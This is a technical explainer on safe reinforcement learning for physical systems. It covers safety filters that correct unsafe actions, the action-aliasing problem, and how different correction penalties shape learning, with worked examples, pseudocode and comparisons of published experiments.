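# Penalizing safety-filter corrections so that reinforcement learning policies learn to respect constraints

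## Safety filters, corrected actions and the learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A learning program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well. On a robot, a car or a cooling plant, some of those trials can cause damage, so engineers often put a safety filter between the agent and the machine. The filter checks each proposed action before the machine executes it and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

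The filter protects the machine, but the agent can keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it never experiences their consequences. Many training methods therefore penalize the agent for each correction. This correction penalty usually grows with the distance between the action the agent proposed and the action the filter let through.

### Basic terms of reinforcement learning

The state x describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, orientation and velocities. The action u is the vector that the agent sends to the system at that moment, such as the thrust of each rotor. The system then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r, a number that measures how well the step served the task. In reinforcement learning, the agent is usually not given the system's dynamics or the formula for the reward, so it must learn from experience.

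The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When the reward includes a correction penalty, it helps to separately track the task return, which is the accumulated reward without any penalty.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In current practice, it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that takes the state as input. A deterministic policy outputs one action, while a stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return J.

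A critic is a second network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates future return. In the form that matters most here it is a function q(x,u): the return the agent can expect if it takes action u in state x and follows its policy from then on. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the resulting update direction for a deterministic policy as

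∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇q(x,u) ],

where the first gradient on the right is with respect to the policy's parameters and the second with respect to the action. The slope of the critic gives the direction in which a change of action would raise the return, and the derivative of the policy converts that into a change of parameters. Where the critic has no slope, the policy receives no direction. Algorithms for stochastic policies work somewhat differently: they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic expected and lower the probability of the rest.

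### What a safety filter does

An unsafe action rarely causes an accident immediately. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state where no steering can keep it there. A filter therefore has to block actions that lead to such states, well before any constraint is violated.

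It should also interfere as little as possible. The ideal filter that Wabersich and colleagues define would choose, among all safe courses of action, the one with the smallest total deviation from the desired inputs over all future time. Nobody can usually build this, because the filter does not know in advance what the agent will propose later. Practical filters settle for less, and many correct one action at a time by projection, which means picking the safe action closest to the proposed one. With U(x) for the set of safe actions in state x, the corrected action is

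Φ(x,u) = the action v in U(x) that minimizes ½‖v − u‖².

If u is already safe, the closest safe action is u itself, so the filter changes nothing. The correction is the difference between u and Φ(x,u). Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity guarantees that there is only one closest safe action.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish projection from action replacement, which substitutes a random safe action or the output of a backup controller, and from action masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions. In their tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Projection is convenient for a penalty, however, because the size of the correction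 is exactly the distance from the proposed action to the safe set. A backup controller's action may be unrelated to the proposed one, so a large difference between the two need not mean that the proposed action was very unsafe.

The safe action set itself has to come from some model of the system, and three constructions are common.

A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative on the safe set, and a limit on how fast it may decrease restricts which actions are allowed. In discrete time, h at the next state must be at least ρ times h at the current state, with ρ between 0 and 1. If the system starts with h ≥ 0, h therefore never becomes negative. Finding a suitable h can be hard.

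A predictive filter solves a short planning problem at every step. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposed action, respects all constraints and ends in a region already known to be safe. This takes more computation during operation than the other methods, but less beforehand.

An invariant set is a set of states that some controller can keep the system in forever. A robust invariant set also accounts for disturbances, and an action is then safe if every possible next state is still in the set.

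### The correction for a single linear constraint

Finding the closest safe action generally requires a numerical solver, but when the only constraint is a linear one, aᵀu ≥ b, a formula gives the answer. The vector a and the number b may both depend on the state.

The task is to minimize ½‖v − u‖² over all v with aᵀv ≥ b. If u satisfies the constraint, v = u is the answer. If it does not, the closest permitted point lies on the boundary, where aᵀv = b. The standard optimality condition (setting the gradient of ½‖v − u‖² − λ(aᵀv − b) to zero) gives v = u + λa for some number λ ≥ 0, so the shortest way to the boundary runs along a. Substituting this into aᵀv = b gives aᵀu + λ‖a‖² = b, hence λ = (b − aᵀu)/‖a‖². The corrected action is therefore

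Φ(x,u) = u + (b − aᵀu) a / ‖a‖² if aᵀu < b, and Φ(x,u) = u otherwise.

The length of the correction is (b − aᵀu)/‖a‖, so it grows in direct proportion to the violation.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used this formula in an early safety layer for neural network policies. They had no hand-written model of the constraint, so they trained a network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to predict how each safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall, would respond to an action. They made the prediction linear in the action so that the formula would apply. The formula holds only if at most one constraint is active at a time. They considered this assumption reasonable for an object avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

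In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression from a control barrier function, h. In their simplest case, the action is the robot's velocity, a is the gradient of h, and b is −αh, where α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. They train in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where running a solver at every step would take a lot of computation. Suppose h is the distance to a wall, α is 1 per second, and the robot is 2 metres away. It may approach the wall at no more than 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter reduces the approach speed to 2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

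### Where the filter sits during training

The simplest arrangement is to train the agent without a filter and add one at deployment. The agent then trains on a different system from the one it will control, because the filter changes its actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes chattering as a typical result. The controller repeatedly pushes against a constraint and the filter stops it, which makes the motion jerky and inefficient. In the paper's experiments on a small real quadrotor, a policy trained this way followed its reference path poorly once the filter was on. Training without a filter also leaves the agent unprotected while it learns.

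The alternative is filtered training, in which the system executes the corrected action from the start. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. It used control barrier functions and a model of the dynamics that improved as data came in. On an inverted pendulum and a simulated car-following task, the method stayed safe throughout learning and needed much less experience than the algorithms it was compared with. There are two ways to set up filtered training, which differ in what information the learning algorithm receives about the filter.

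One approach treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action u in state x, the system executes the filtered action Φ(x,u), and the agent observes the resulting state and reward as if they had followed from u. The main advantage is that any learning algorithm can run unchanged. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, must record the proposed action because they adjust its probability. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they may record the corrected action instead.

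The filter can also be treated as the last layer of the policy. The policy's output is then Φ(x,π(x)), the critic evaluates only safe actions, and the training signal passes back through the filter by the chain rule, as the derivative of Φ times the derivative of π. This gives the learning algorithm direct information about how the corrected action changes with the proposed one, but it requires a differentiable filter and more computation. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues meets the differentiability requirement with little computation because its closed form has a derivative almost everywhere.

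Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. The parameter updates are also identical for one family of algorithms, which use stochastic policies and a critic that estimates the value of states rather than individual actions. With deterministic policies, the updates differ and training may produce different policies.

### Why a corrected policy can stay unsafe

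Filtered training keeps the system safe whether or not the policy improves, but the policy may come to depend on the filter. In the wall example, proposals to approach at 3, 5 or 50 metres per second all lead to the same executed velocity, next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It leaves the agent with no reason to prefer a nearly safe proposal to a wildly unsafe one.

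A task with one step and a single number as its action shows the problem. The filter allows only u ≤ 1, so Φ(u) is the smaller of u and 1. The task reward is −(a − 2)², where a now stands for the executed action. This reward is highest at 2, which the filter forbids, and the best safe action is 1. With only one step, the return equals the reward.

| Proposed action u | Executed action Φ(u) | Size of correction | Task reward |
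|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

For any u of 1 or more, the filter outputs 1 and the reward is −(1 − 2)² = −1. Every such proposal is optimal under the filter, but only u = 1 is safe without it. The reward has slope 2(2 − u) below 1, which pushes the policy upwards, and slope zero above 1. A deterministic policy that starts at 5 therefore stays there, while one that starts at 0 rises until an update takes it to 1 or above and then stops changing.

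Random exploration makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose a stochastic policy centres its proposed actions on 1. About half of them fall below 1 and earn less than −1, while the rest earn −1 however large they are. Moving the centre upwards means fewer proposed actions fall below 1, so the expected reward rises as the policy moves further into the unsafe region.

The correction penalty removes this indifference by adding a term for the correction to the cost that the agent minimizes. The usual reference is Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, though later papers tend to cite the 2021 journal version. In their first experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing upright without tipping over. The cost at each step was the squared distance from the upright angle plus the squared difference between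 the proposed torque and the torque the filter applied. They credited Akametalu and colleagues (2014) with observing that such a term speeds up learning. In the second experiment, a simulated drone approached a landing point close to the ground, and the size of the correction had a weight of 100, while the distances to the target had a weight of 1. The drone respected its constraints in all 240 learning episodes, and the filter never intervened on the best trajectory. Both experiments compared filtered with unfiltered learning, so they do not show how much of the result was due to the penalty.

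The other early work that Markgraf and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both cite for penalties of this kind is Wang's 2022 paper on motion planners with control barrier functions. Markgraf and colleagues describe such penalties as a common remedy when the filter is part of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a penalty each time the safety check intervened improved training in their benchmarks.

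## Ways to turn a correction into a penalty

A correction is a vector and a reward is a single number, so a training method needs a function that turns one into the other. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the general form as

r − w P(u, Φ),

where r is the task reward for the executed action, P is the penalty function and w is the penalty weight. They prefer penalizing corrections to penalizing violated constraints because the filter steps in before a violation happens, and because the size of the correction indicates how unsafe the proposed action was.

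Most choices of P depend only on the length of the correction, d = ‖u − Φ(x,u)‖. With projection, d is the distance from the proposed action to the safe set. A predictive filter that also reduces later deviations may make a larger correction now, in which case d overstates that distance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set their predictive filter to minimize only the current deviation during training, and both the current and next deviations during evaluation.

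For learning, the slope of P matters more than its value. The slope is how fast the penalty falls as the proposed action moves closer to the safe set. For a single linear constraint aᵀu ≥ b, the length of the correction is d = (b − aᵀu)/‖a‖. Moving the proposed action a small distance s in the direction of a shortens the correction by s, and moving it at right angles to a leaves the length unchanged. Every penalty that rises with d therefore pushes the proposed action straight towards the corrected one, and the penalty functions differ only in how hard they push at each distance.

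### Constant, plain and squared penalties

A constant penalty is 1 whenever the filter changes the action and 0 otherwise, so it jumps at the boundary of the safe set and is flat everywhere else. A stochastic policy can still learn from the jump if it samples actions on both sides. Suppose actions up to 1 are safe and the policy samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the distribution is centred on 1.5, about 16% of the samples are safe and avoid the penalty, so training makes them more likely. If it is centred on 5, fewer than one sample in a trillion is safe. The rest all receive the same penalty, so the policy learns nothing from them. The constant penalty thus fails where the proposed actions are most unsafe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object more generally that a constant penalty ignores how unsafe the action was.

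The designer also has to choose a threshold below which a difference does not count as a correction, because numerical solvers return an action slightly different from the proposed one even when the proposed one is safe. A constant penalty makes more sense for action replacement, where the size of the correction carries little information.

The plain distance, P = d, has a slope of 1 at every distance, so it pushes the proposed action toward the safe set as strongly just outside the boundary as far away from it. The push stops abruptly at the boundary. An update can therefore overshoot into the safe set, the task reward may then pull the proposed action back out, and the policy can end up hovering around the boundary. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use this penalty in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, where they learn the safety filter as well as the policy.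 They normalize actions to lie between −1 and 1 and subtract d from the reward without a separate weight.

Markgraf and colleagues describe the squared distance, P = d², as a common choice. Its slope is 2d, so it discourages very unsafe actions strongly and slightly unsafe ones very little. One correction of length 2 gets the same penalty as 400 corrections of length 0.1. The penalty can therefore dominate the task reward early in training, when many proposed actions are far from safe. In the quadrotor tasks of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the task reward depends on the distance to a reference position and never exceeds 1 per step. With w = 1, the penalty for any correction longer than 1 is therefore larger than the maximum task reward for a step.

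The one-step task with the limit u ≤ 1 shows how these slopes affect learning. A deterministic policy that starts by proposing u = 5 needs a correction of 4. The task reward has no slope there, so only the penalty can move the policy. Suppose the critic is accurate and each update moves the proposed action by 0.05 times the slope of P.

- With the constant penalty, the proposed action stays at 5.
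- With the plain distance, it falls by 0.05 per update and reaches the boundary after 80 updates.
- With the squared distance, each update removes a tenth of the remaining correction. After 22 updates the correction is 0.39, while the plain distance still leaves 2.9. After 80 updates it is just under 0.001, and it never quite reaches zero.

### Units and action ranges

The length of a correction depends on the units of the action. Suppose a drone's action consists of a thrust between 0 and 20 newtons and a pitch angle between −0.25 and 0.25 radians. The filter corrects the thrust by 1 newton, a twentieth of its range, and the angle by 0.1 radians, a fifth of its range. The squared length of the correction is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, and the thrust accounts for 99% of it. If the designer expresses the angle in degrees instead, the drone's motion is the same, but the angle correction becomes 5.7,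 the squared length becomes 33.8, and the angle accounts for 97% of it.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each entry of the correction by half the width of that action's permitted range before squaring:

P = ‖(u − Φ) ⊘ Δ‖²,

where Δ lists the half-ranges and ⊘ stands for division entry by entry. In the drone example the half-ranges are 10 newtons and 0.25 radians, so the penalty is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 in either unit, and the angle accounts for 94% of it. The slope still grows in proportion to d and still fades near the boundary. If the policy only proposes actions within the permitted range, however, each entry can add at most 4 to the penalty. Kushwaha and Biron added the penalty because some of their training runs stalled when the filter mapped much of the action range to a single action. Within such a region the penalty still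 grows with the distance to the boundary, which gives the policy a direction again.

If all actions have the same half-range, the scaling is equivalent to a different choice of w. It matters only when the ranges differ, as they usually do with mixed units. Eisele and colleagues avoid the issue by normalizing the actions first. Normalizing before the filter also keeps the filter and the penalty consistent, because the filter measures distance too when it finds the closest safe action. In raw units, the choice between newtons and kilonewtons affects which part of the action the filter tends to change.

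Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments do not test this problem because the actions were four rotor thrusts in simulation and two angles on the real drone. However, a weight of 1 may not mean the same thing in those two settings.

Scaling by range also has a weakness, because the penalty depends on how wide a range the designer permits. On Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotors, the thrust can vary by only 10% of hover thrust in either direction. A correction of 5% of hover thrust is half of that 10% half-range, so the penalty is 0.25w. If the permitted range were twice as wide, the penalty for the same correction would be a quarter as large.

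### The bounded penalty and the barrier violation

In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues add the following to the task reward, multiplied by a weight:

r_cbf = min(aᵀu − b, 0) + exp(−‖u − Φ‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts are zero when the proposed action is safe and negative when it is not. The exponential part is close to the squared-distance penalty −d²/σ² for short corrections and levels off at −1 for long ones. Yang and colleagues chose it because this bound gives a smooth learning signal without destabilizing training relative to the task rewards. The parameter σ, which they set to 0.5 in a navigation task, determines where the curve levels off. With that setting, the curve is steepest at d = σ/√2, or about 0.35, and its slope at d = 2 is only about two millionths.

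On its own, the bounded penalty gives the agent no direction for improving very unsafe actions. For the robot that may approach a wall at no more than 2 metres per second, proposed speeds of 5 and 50 need corrections of 3 and 48. The bounded penalty is −1 for both to more than ten decimal places, so the agent again has no reason to prefer 5 to 50.

The other part of the formula supplies the missing slope. It is the barrier violation, meaning the amount by which the proposed action falls short of the condition aᵀu ≥ b. For one linear constraint, the closed-form correction has length d = (b − aᵀu)/‖a‖, so the barrier violation b − aᵀu is the distance multiplied by ‖a‖. The whole formula becomes

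r_cbf = −‖a‖ d + exp(−d²/σ²) − 1.

In the navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. Its gradient a has length 1, so the first part is exactly −d. The proposed speeds of 5 and 50 now receive penalties of 4 and 49. The bounded part mainly adds slope close to the boundary, where the total rises from 1 to about 2.7 before falling back to 1. The sum has no lower limit, so the argument about stability covers only the bounded part. Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the complete formula, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

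The factor ‖a‖ is not always constant. In their stair-climbing task, a describes how the joint velocities of a humanoid robot's leg move its foot towards the next step, so ‖a‖ changes with the leg's posture. A correction of the same size is penalized more in postures where the joints move the foot further. The bounded part in that task compares foot positions instead of velocities, so σ is a length there.

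The barrier violation also avoids the problem of units, because the product aᵀu is the rate at which the action changes h and has the same value whatever units the individual actions use. For example, converting an angle from radians to degrees multiplies one entry of u by 57.3 and divides the matching entry of a by 57.3. However, the designer needs explicit values of a and b, which a predictive filter does not normally supply. The designer can compute a distance with any filter that returns an action.

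With several constraints, the simple relation between violation and distance no longer holds. If two actions must each stay at or below 1 and the agent proposes 2 for both, the violations add up to 2 but the correction has length √2, about 1.41. Kushwaha and Biron offer the squared violation of each constraint as an optional term for training the policy, alongside their scaled distance.

### The penalties side by side

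The table gives the term each penalty adds to the reward, for w = 1 and a single action. The slope is in brackets.

| Penalty | Term in the reward | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1 if d > 0 | −1 (0) | −1 (0) | −1 (0) |
| Distance | −d | −0.1 (1) | −0.5 (1) | −2 (1) |
| Squared distance | −d² | −0.01 (0.2) | −0.25 (1) | −4 (4) |
| Squared distance, scaled by a half-range of 2 | −(d/2)² | −0.0025 (0.05) | −0.0625 (0.25) | −1 (1) |
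| Bounded, σ = 0.5 | exp(−d²/σ²) − 1 | −0.04 (0.77) | −0.63 (1.47) | −1 (0.000002) |
| CBF-RL, σ = 0.5 and ‖a‖ = 1 | −d + exp(−d²/σ²) − 1 | −0.14 (1.77) | −1.13 (2.47) | −3 (1) |

Changing w multiplies a whole row by the same factor, so it cannot turn one form into another. With a weight of 5, the squared distance has the same slope as the plain distance at a distance of 0.1, but 20 times its slope at a distance of 2.

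### Evidence for proportional over constant penalties

The slopes give a good theoretical reason to prefer a penalty that grows with the correction. The experimental evidence is thinner.

Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that two of them, Markgraf and Althoff, wrote on price-based demand response, in which electricity users adjust their consumption to changing prices. The paper used several learning agents, and Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none. They give no figures. The exact formula is also unclear, because the field uses "proportional" loosely. Markgraf and colleagues, for example, apply the word to the squared distance in their own experiments.

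Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reportedly confirmed the result on a real quadrotor. The published comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's form, because the policies trained with a squared correction penalty also had an active filter and safe starting states. The other group of policies had none of these. One policy in that group received a constant penalty of 1 for each step that violated a constraint, and another received no penalty. The best policy in the first group reached a task return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 311.7 for the policy with the constant penalty and 263.5 for the one with no penalty.

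The top two differ by 4.4, which is no larger than the spread the paper reports for the second. The constant penalty also applied to violations rather than to the filter's interventions, and the groups differed in two other ways. The comparison supports the training method as a whole, but it provides little evidence on whether constant or proportional correction penalties work better.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that the squared distance gave the best results in their experiments, but they do not list the alternatives or publish figures for them. A direct test would vary P while keeping the filter, the learning algorithm and the starting states the same. It would also have to tune w separately for each form of P, since the table shows that the same weight can produce very different penalties.

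### Distance is not danger

Distance-based penalties rest on the assumption that larger corrections prevent worse outcomes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Learn With Imagination* that the size of a correction may not reflect how the original action would have affected safety. Preventing a crash can take a smaller correction than preventing a trivial constraint violation.

For example, a car's action might be the angle between its heading and the road. Over the next second, the car moves sideways by roughly its speed times this angle, and the filter limits this movement to the free space beside the car.

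| | On a motorway | In a car park |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Free space at the side | 0.6 m to a guard rail | 0.1 m to a painted line |
| Largest safe angle | 0.02 rad | 0.1 rad |
| Proposed angle | 0.05 rad | 0.4 rad |
| Length of the correction | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Squared length | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| Overshoot without the filter | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |

The squared-distance penalty is 100 times as large for crossing a painted line at walking pace as for steering into a guard rail at 30 metres per second. Scaling by the range of the steering angle would not change this ratio, because the range is the same in both states.

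The objection concerns comparisons between states. Within one state and for one linear constraint, ‖a‖ is fixed, so a longer correction always means a larger violation, and the penalty still pushes the proposed action in the right direction. But a policy network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. The relative size of the penalties then determines which state takes priority, which in this example would be the car park.

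The barrier violation ranks the two states better. If h is the free space after one second, ‖a‖ equals the speed, and multiplying it by the size of the correction gives violations of 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Sun and colleagues propose a more general measure that uses a safety index φ, which is positive in unsafe states. They take the difference between φ after the proposed action and φ after the corrected action. With φ = −h, this again gives 0.9 and 0.3. The measure doesn't require a linear constraint, but it does require a model or simulator that can predict the result of an action the system never executes.

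Even these two measures give the same penalty per metre for crossing the guard rail as for crossing the painted line, because they count only the distance beyond the boundary. To penalize hitting the rail more per metre, the designer has to weight the two constraints differently or make the index depend on speed.

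## Adding the penalty to the reward

The simplest way to make a penalty function influence the policy's parameters is to add the penalty to the reward, because the learning algorithm handles a penalized reward like any other. The examples below use the squared distance as the penalty.

### One training step

The listing shows filtered training with a deterministic policy π, a critic q and an off-policy algorithm.

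```
repeat:
    u = π(x) + noise                    # propose
    a = Φ(x, u)                         # correct
    r, x' = system(x, a)                # execute
    p = r − w‖u − a‖²                   # penalize
    store (x, u, p, x')
    for a batch of stored steps:
        y = p + γ q(x', π(x'))          # target
        move q(x, u) towards y          # update the critic
        move θ along ∇π(x)·∇q(x, π(x))  # update the policy
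    x = x'
```

The agent adds random noise to its proposed action so that it explores, and the program stores each penalized step in a buffer.

The critic learns from steps drawn from this buffer. The target y is the stored reward plus the critic's estimate of the rewards that follow, and each update moves q(x,u) towards y. Over many updates, information about later rewards spreads back to earlier states. The policy update follows the critic's slope at the action the policy currently proposes.

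The filter runs only once per step. The target uses the next proposed action, π(x′), without correcting it, because q already stands for the return a proposed action earns after filtering.

Kushwaha and Biron store both actions and the plain task reward, and subtract the penalty only when they update the critic, so a change to w also applies to old data. An on-policy algorithm collects steps the same way, but learns from a fresh batch and then discards it.

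In the one-step task with the limit u ≤ 1 and the reward −(a − 2)², suppose the policy proposes 1.5. The filter lowers this to 1, so the task reward is −1 and the correction is 0.5. The program stores the action 1.5 with a reward of −1 − 0.25w.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

Because of action aliasing, an accurate critic has a slope of 0 at u = 1.5, so without a penalty the policy does not change.

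With the penalty, the reward for any u above 1 is −1 − w(u − 1)², which has a slope of −2w(u − 1). At u = 1.5, the slope is −w. Because the slope is negative, smaller proposals get a higher reward, so the update moves the policy towards the boundary. With w = 1, for example, the reward is −1.16 for proposing 1.4 and −1.36 for proposing 1.6.

In this task, a policy stuck at 1.5 loses no task return while the filter is on, because the filtered action happens to be the best safe action. The policy can lose return if the best action lies inside the safe set. Suppose the task reward is −a², which is highest at 0. A policy that proposes 1.5 executes 1 and earns −1, although it could safely earn 0. The critic is flat above 1, so it gives the policy no signal to move toward 0. The penalty moves the proposed action down to the edge of the safe set, where a little exploration noise is enough for the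 policy to learn that smaller actions earn more. In such cases, the penalty can raise the task return.

With several actions, the critic is flat only in some directions. Markgraf and colleagues show that projection maps an unsafe action to a given boundary point if the action lies straight out from the boundary at that point. For the robot near a wall, changing the approach speed beyond the limit makes no difference, but changing the sideways speed still does. The problem is worse at corners. If two actions must each stay at or below 1, projection maps every proposal in which both exceed 1 to (1, 1), so the critic is flat in both directions.

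They illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions, then updated a single action 50 times along the critic's gradient. Without a filter, the action reached the safe optimum. With a filter in the environment, it ended outside the safe set, and even its corrected version was not the best safe action.

Stochastic policies have the same problem. Markgraf and colleagues prove that aliased actions also exceed the critic's estimate by the same amount, so the training update does not favour one over another. Suppose that, in the one-step task, a policy samples the actions 4.5 and 5.5 from a distribution centred on 5. Without a penalty, both earn −1. With a penalty, they earn −1 − 12.25w and −1 − 20.25w, so training makes the smaller action more likely.

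Clipping an action to its permitted range also causes aliasing, even without a safety filter. The centre of a normal distribution can lie outside the range, and the system then always receives the same extreme action. Kushwaha and Biron therefore used a distribution confined to the range for the on-policy algorithm PPO. With a normal distribution instead, the average return for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 136 to 58, and one of the five trained policies violated a constraint in every test episode.

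### Future corrections

A critic trained on penalized rewards estimates the penalties to come as well as the task rewards. Because the return is a sum, the two can be separated. Markgraf and colleagues write the penalized critic as

q(x,u) = q_task(x,u) − q_pen(x,u), with q_pen(x,u) = E[ w (d₀² + γd₁² + γ²d₂² + …) ],

where d₀ is the length of the current correction and d₁, d₂ and so on are the lengths of the corrections that follow if the agent keeps to its policy. The policy then follows the slope of q_task minus the slope of q_pen. The reward method needs only one network for this, which learns the difference directly.

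Two aliased proposals lead to the same next state and therefore the same future corrections, so their penalties differ only through the current correction, d₀. For safe proposals, d₀ is always zero, so any difference in penalty comes from future corrections.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, and its approach speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. Each step lasts half a second, and the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at every step after the first.

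| | First proposal: 2 m/s | First proposal: 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance after step 1 | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Correction at step 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance after step 2 | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |
| Correction at step 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Discounted sum of squared corrections, γ = 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.46 |

Both first proposals are safe, so a penalty on the current correction alone would be the same for both. Over three steps, however, the penalties total 1.04w for the faster approach and 0.46w for the slower one. The penalized critic therefore assigns a higher value to slowing down early, before the filter intervenes. It can also steer the policy away from states where the filter would intervene repeatedly. With γ = 0.98, which Kushwaha and Biron use for their quadrotors, the discounted penalty for a correction that recurs at every step forever is 50 times the penalty for a single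 one.

### Which action to store

The listing stores the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms may store the corrected action instead, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues justify by treating the filter as an expert the agent learns from. The penalty is a reason to store the proposed action, because it measures a fault in that action.

Suppose the policy in the one-step task proposes 5. The filter executes 1, the task reward is −1 and the penalty is 16w. There are four ways to store this step:

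| Stored action | Stored reward | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 − 16w | Lowers the value of proposing 5 |
| 1 | −1 − 16w | Lowers the value of the best safe action |
| 1 | −1 | Correct for 1, but no information about 5 |
| 5 and 1, as two records | −1 − 16w and −1 | Correct for both |

The second option is a mistake, because it attaches the penalty to an action that did not need correcting. The third is accurate, but the policy update uses the critic's slope at the proposed action. The critic has no data at 5, so its slope there depends on how the network extrapolates. In this task, the reward still rises with a slope of 2 at the boundary. If the network continues that trend, it will push the policy further into the unsafe region. With the reward −a², the same kind of extrapolation would happen to push the policy back towards safety.

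The designer can avoid the gap by filtering every action before it enters the critic, including the next action in the target, but this takes much more computation. Kushwaha and Biron report that solving the filter's optimization problem for every target action made their training about six times slower.

### An early comparison of the options

Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest early test of these choices on their pendulum and quadrotor benchmark. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and is subject to random disturbances. They compared four variants: adding a penalty, storing the executed action, doing both with two separate records, and doing neither. The penalty was the same for every intervention.

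The experiments used ten random seeds for each learning algorithm. TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, and both train the policy using the gradient of a critic. DQN is also off-policy, but it picks the highest-valued action from a finite set. PPO is on-policy, and the experiments included one version with continuous actions and one with a finite set.

The table gives their results for the quadrotor with projection. Each cell shows the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the filter intervened after training. The last row is the average of the five rows above it.

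| Algorithm | Neither | Penalty | Executed action stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO, finite list | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
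| Average | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) | −0.27 (44%) | −0.24 (30%) |

The penalty has the best average, but almost all of the drop in interventions comes from the two algorithms that choose from a finite list of actions. For the three with continuous actions, the intervention rate fell by at most 3 percentage points. The penalty's constant size may explain the difference. An algorithm with a finite list can learn a separate value or probability for each action, so it only has to learn which actions incur the penalty. A continuous policy needs a slope to learn from, but a constant penalty is flat except at the boundary. The test therefore provides little evidence about penalties that grow with the correction. Markgraf and colleagues later found that a squared penalty clearly improved the performance of a stochastic continuous policy on two similar balancing tasks.

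Storing the executed action did no harm with the three off-policy algorithms, but it hurt both versions of PPO, especially when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. In that case, the intervention rate rose from 23% to 86% for continuous PPO and from 2% to 82% for the finite-list version. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

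Even without a penalty, random replacement needed fewer interventions than projection, at 5% against 52% for SAC and 2% against 46% for finite-list PPO. Although all unsafe proposals are aliases of one another under random replacement, the replacement is usually worse than the best safe action, which works like a penalty. In a one-step task where the safe actions run from 0 to 1 and the filter picks one at random, an unsafe proposal earns −2.33 on average, while proposing 1 directly earns −1. Under projection, the unsafe proposal also earns −1.

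On the pendulum, the penalty made almost no difference. With projection and neither modification, four of the five algorithms ended with no interventions, and the fifth, finite-list PPO, needed them on 3% of steps. Again, only the PPO agents that learned from executed actions clearly failed, with intervention rates of 76% and 28%.

### Learning without a penalty

Many pendulum agents learned to propose safe actions without a penalty, even though the critic should be flat outside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the critic is exactly flat there only if it is exactly right. A trained network is an approximation, and its errors can restore a slope.

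To see how, suppose as a simple model that the network's estimate at u is the average of the true values over all actions within 1 of u. The slope of this estimate at u is half the difference between the true values at u + 1 and u − 1.

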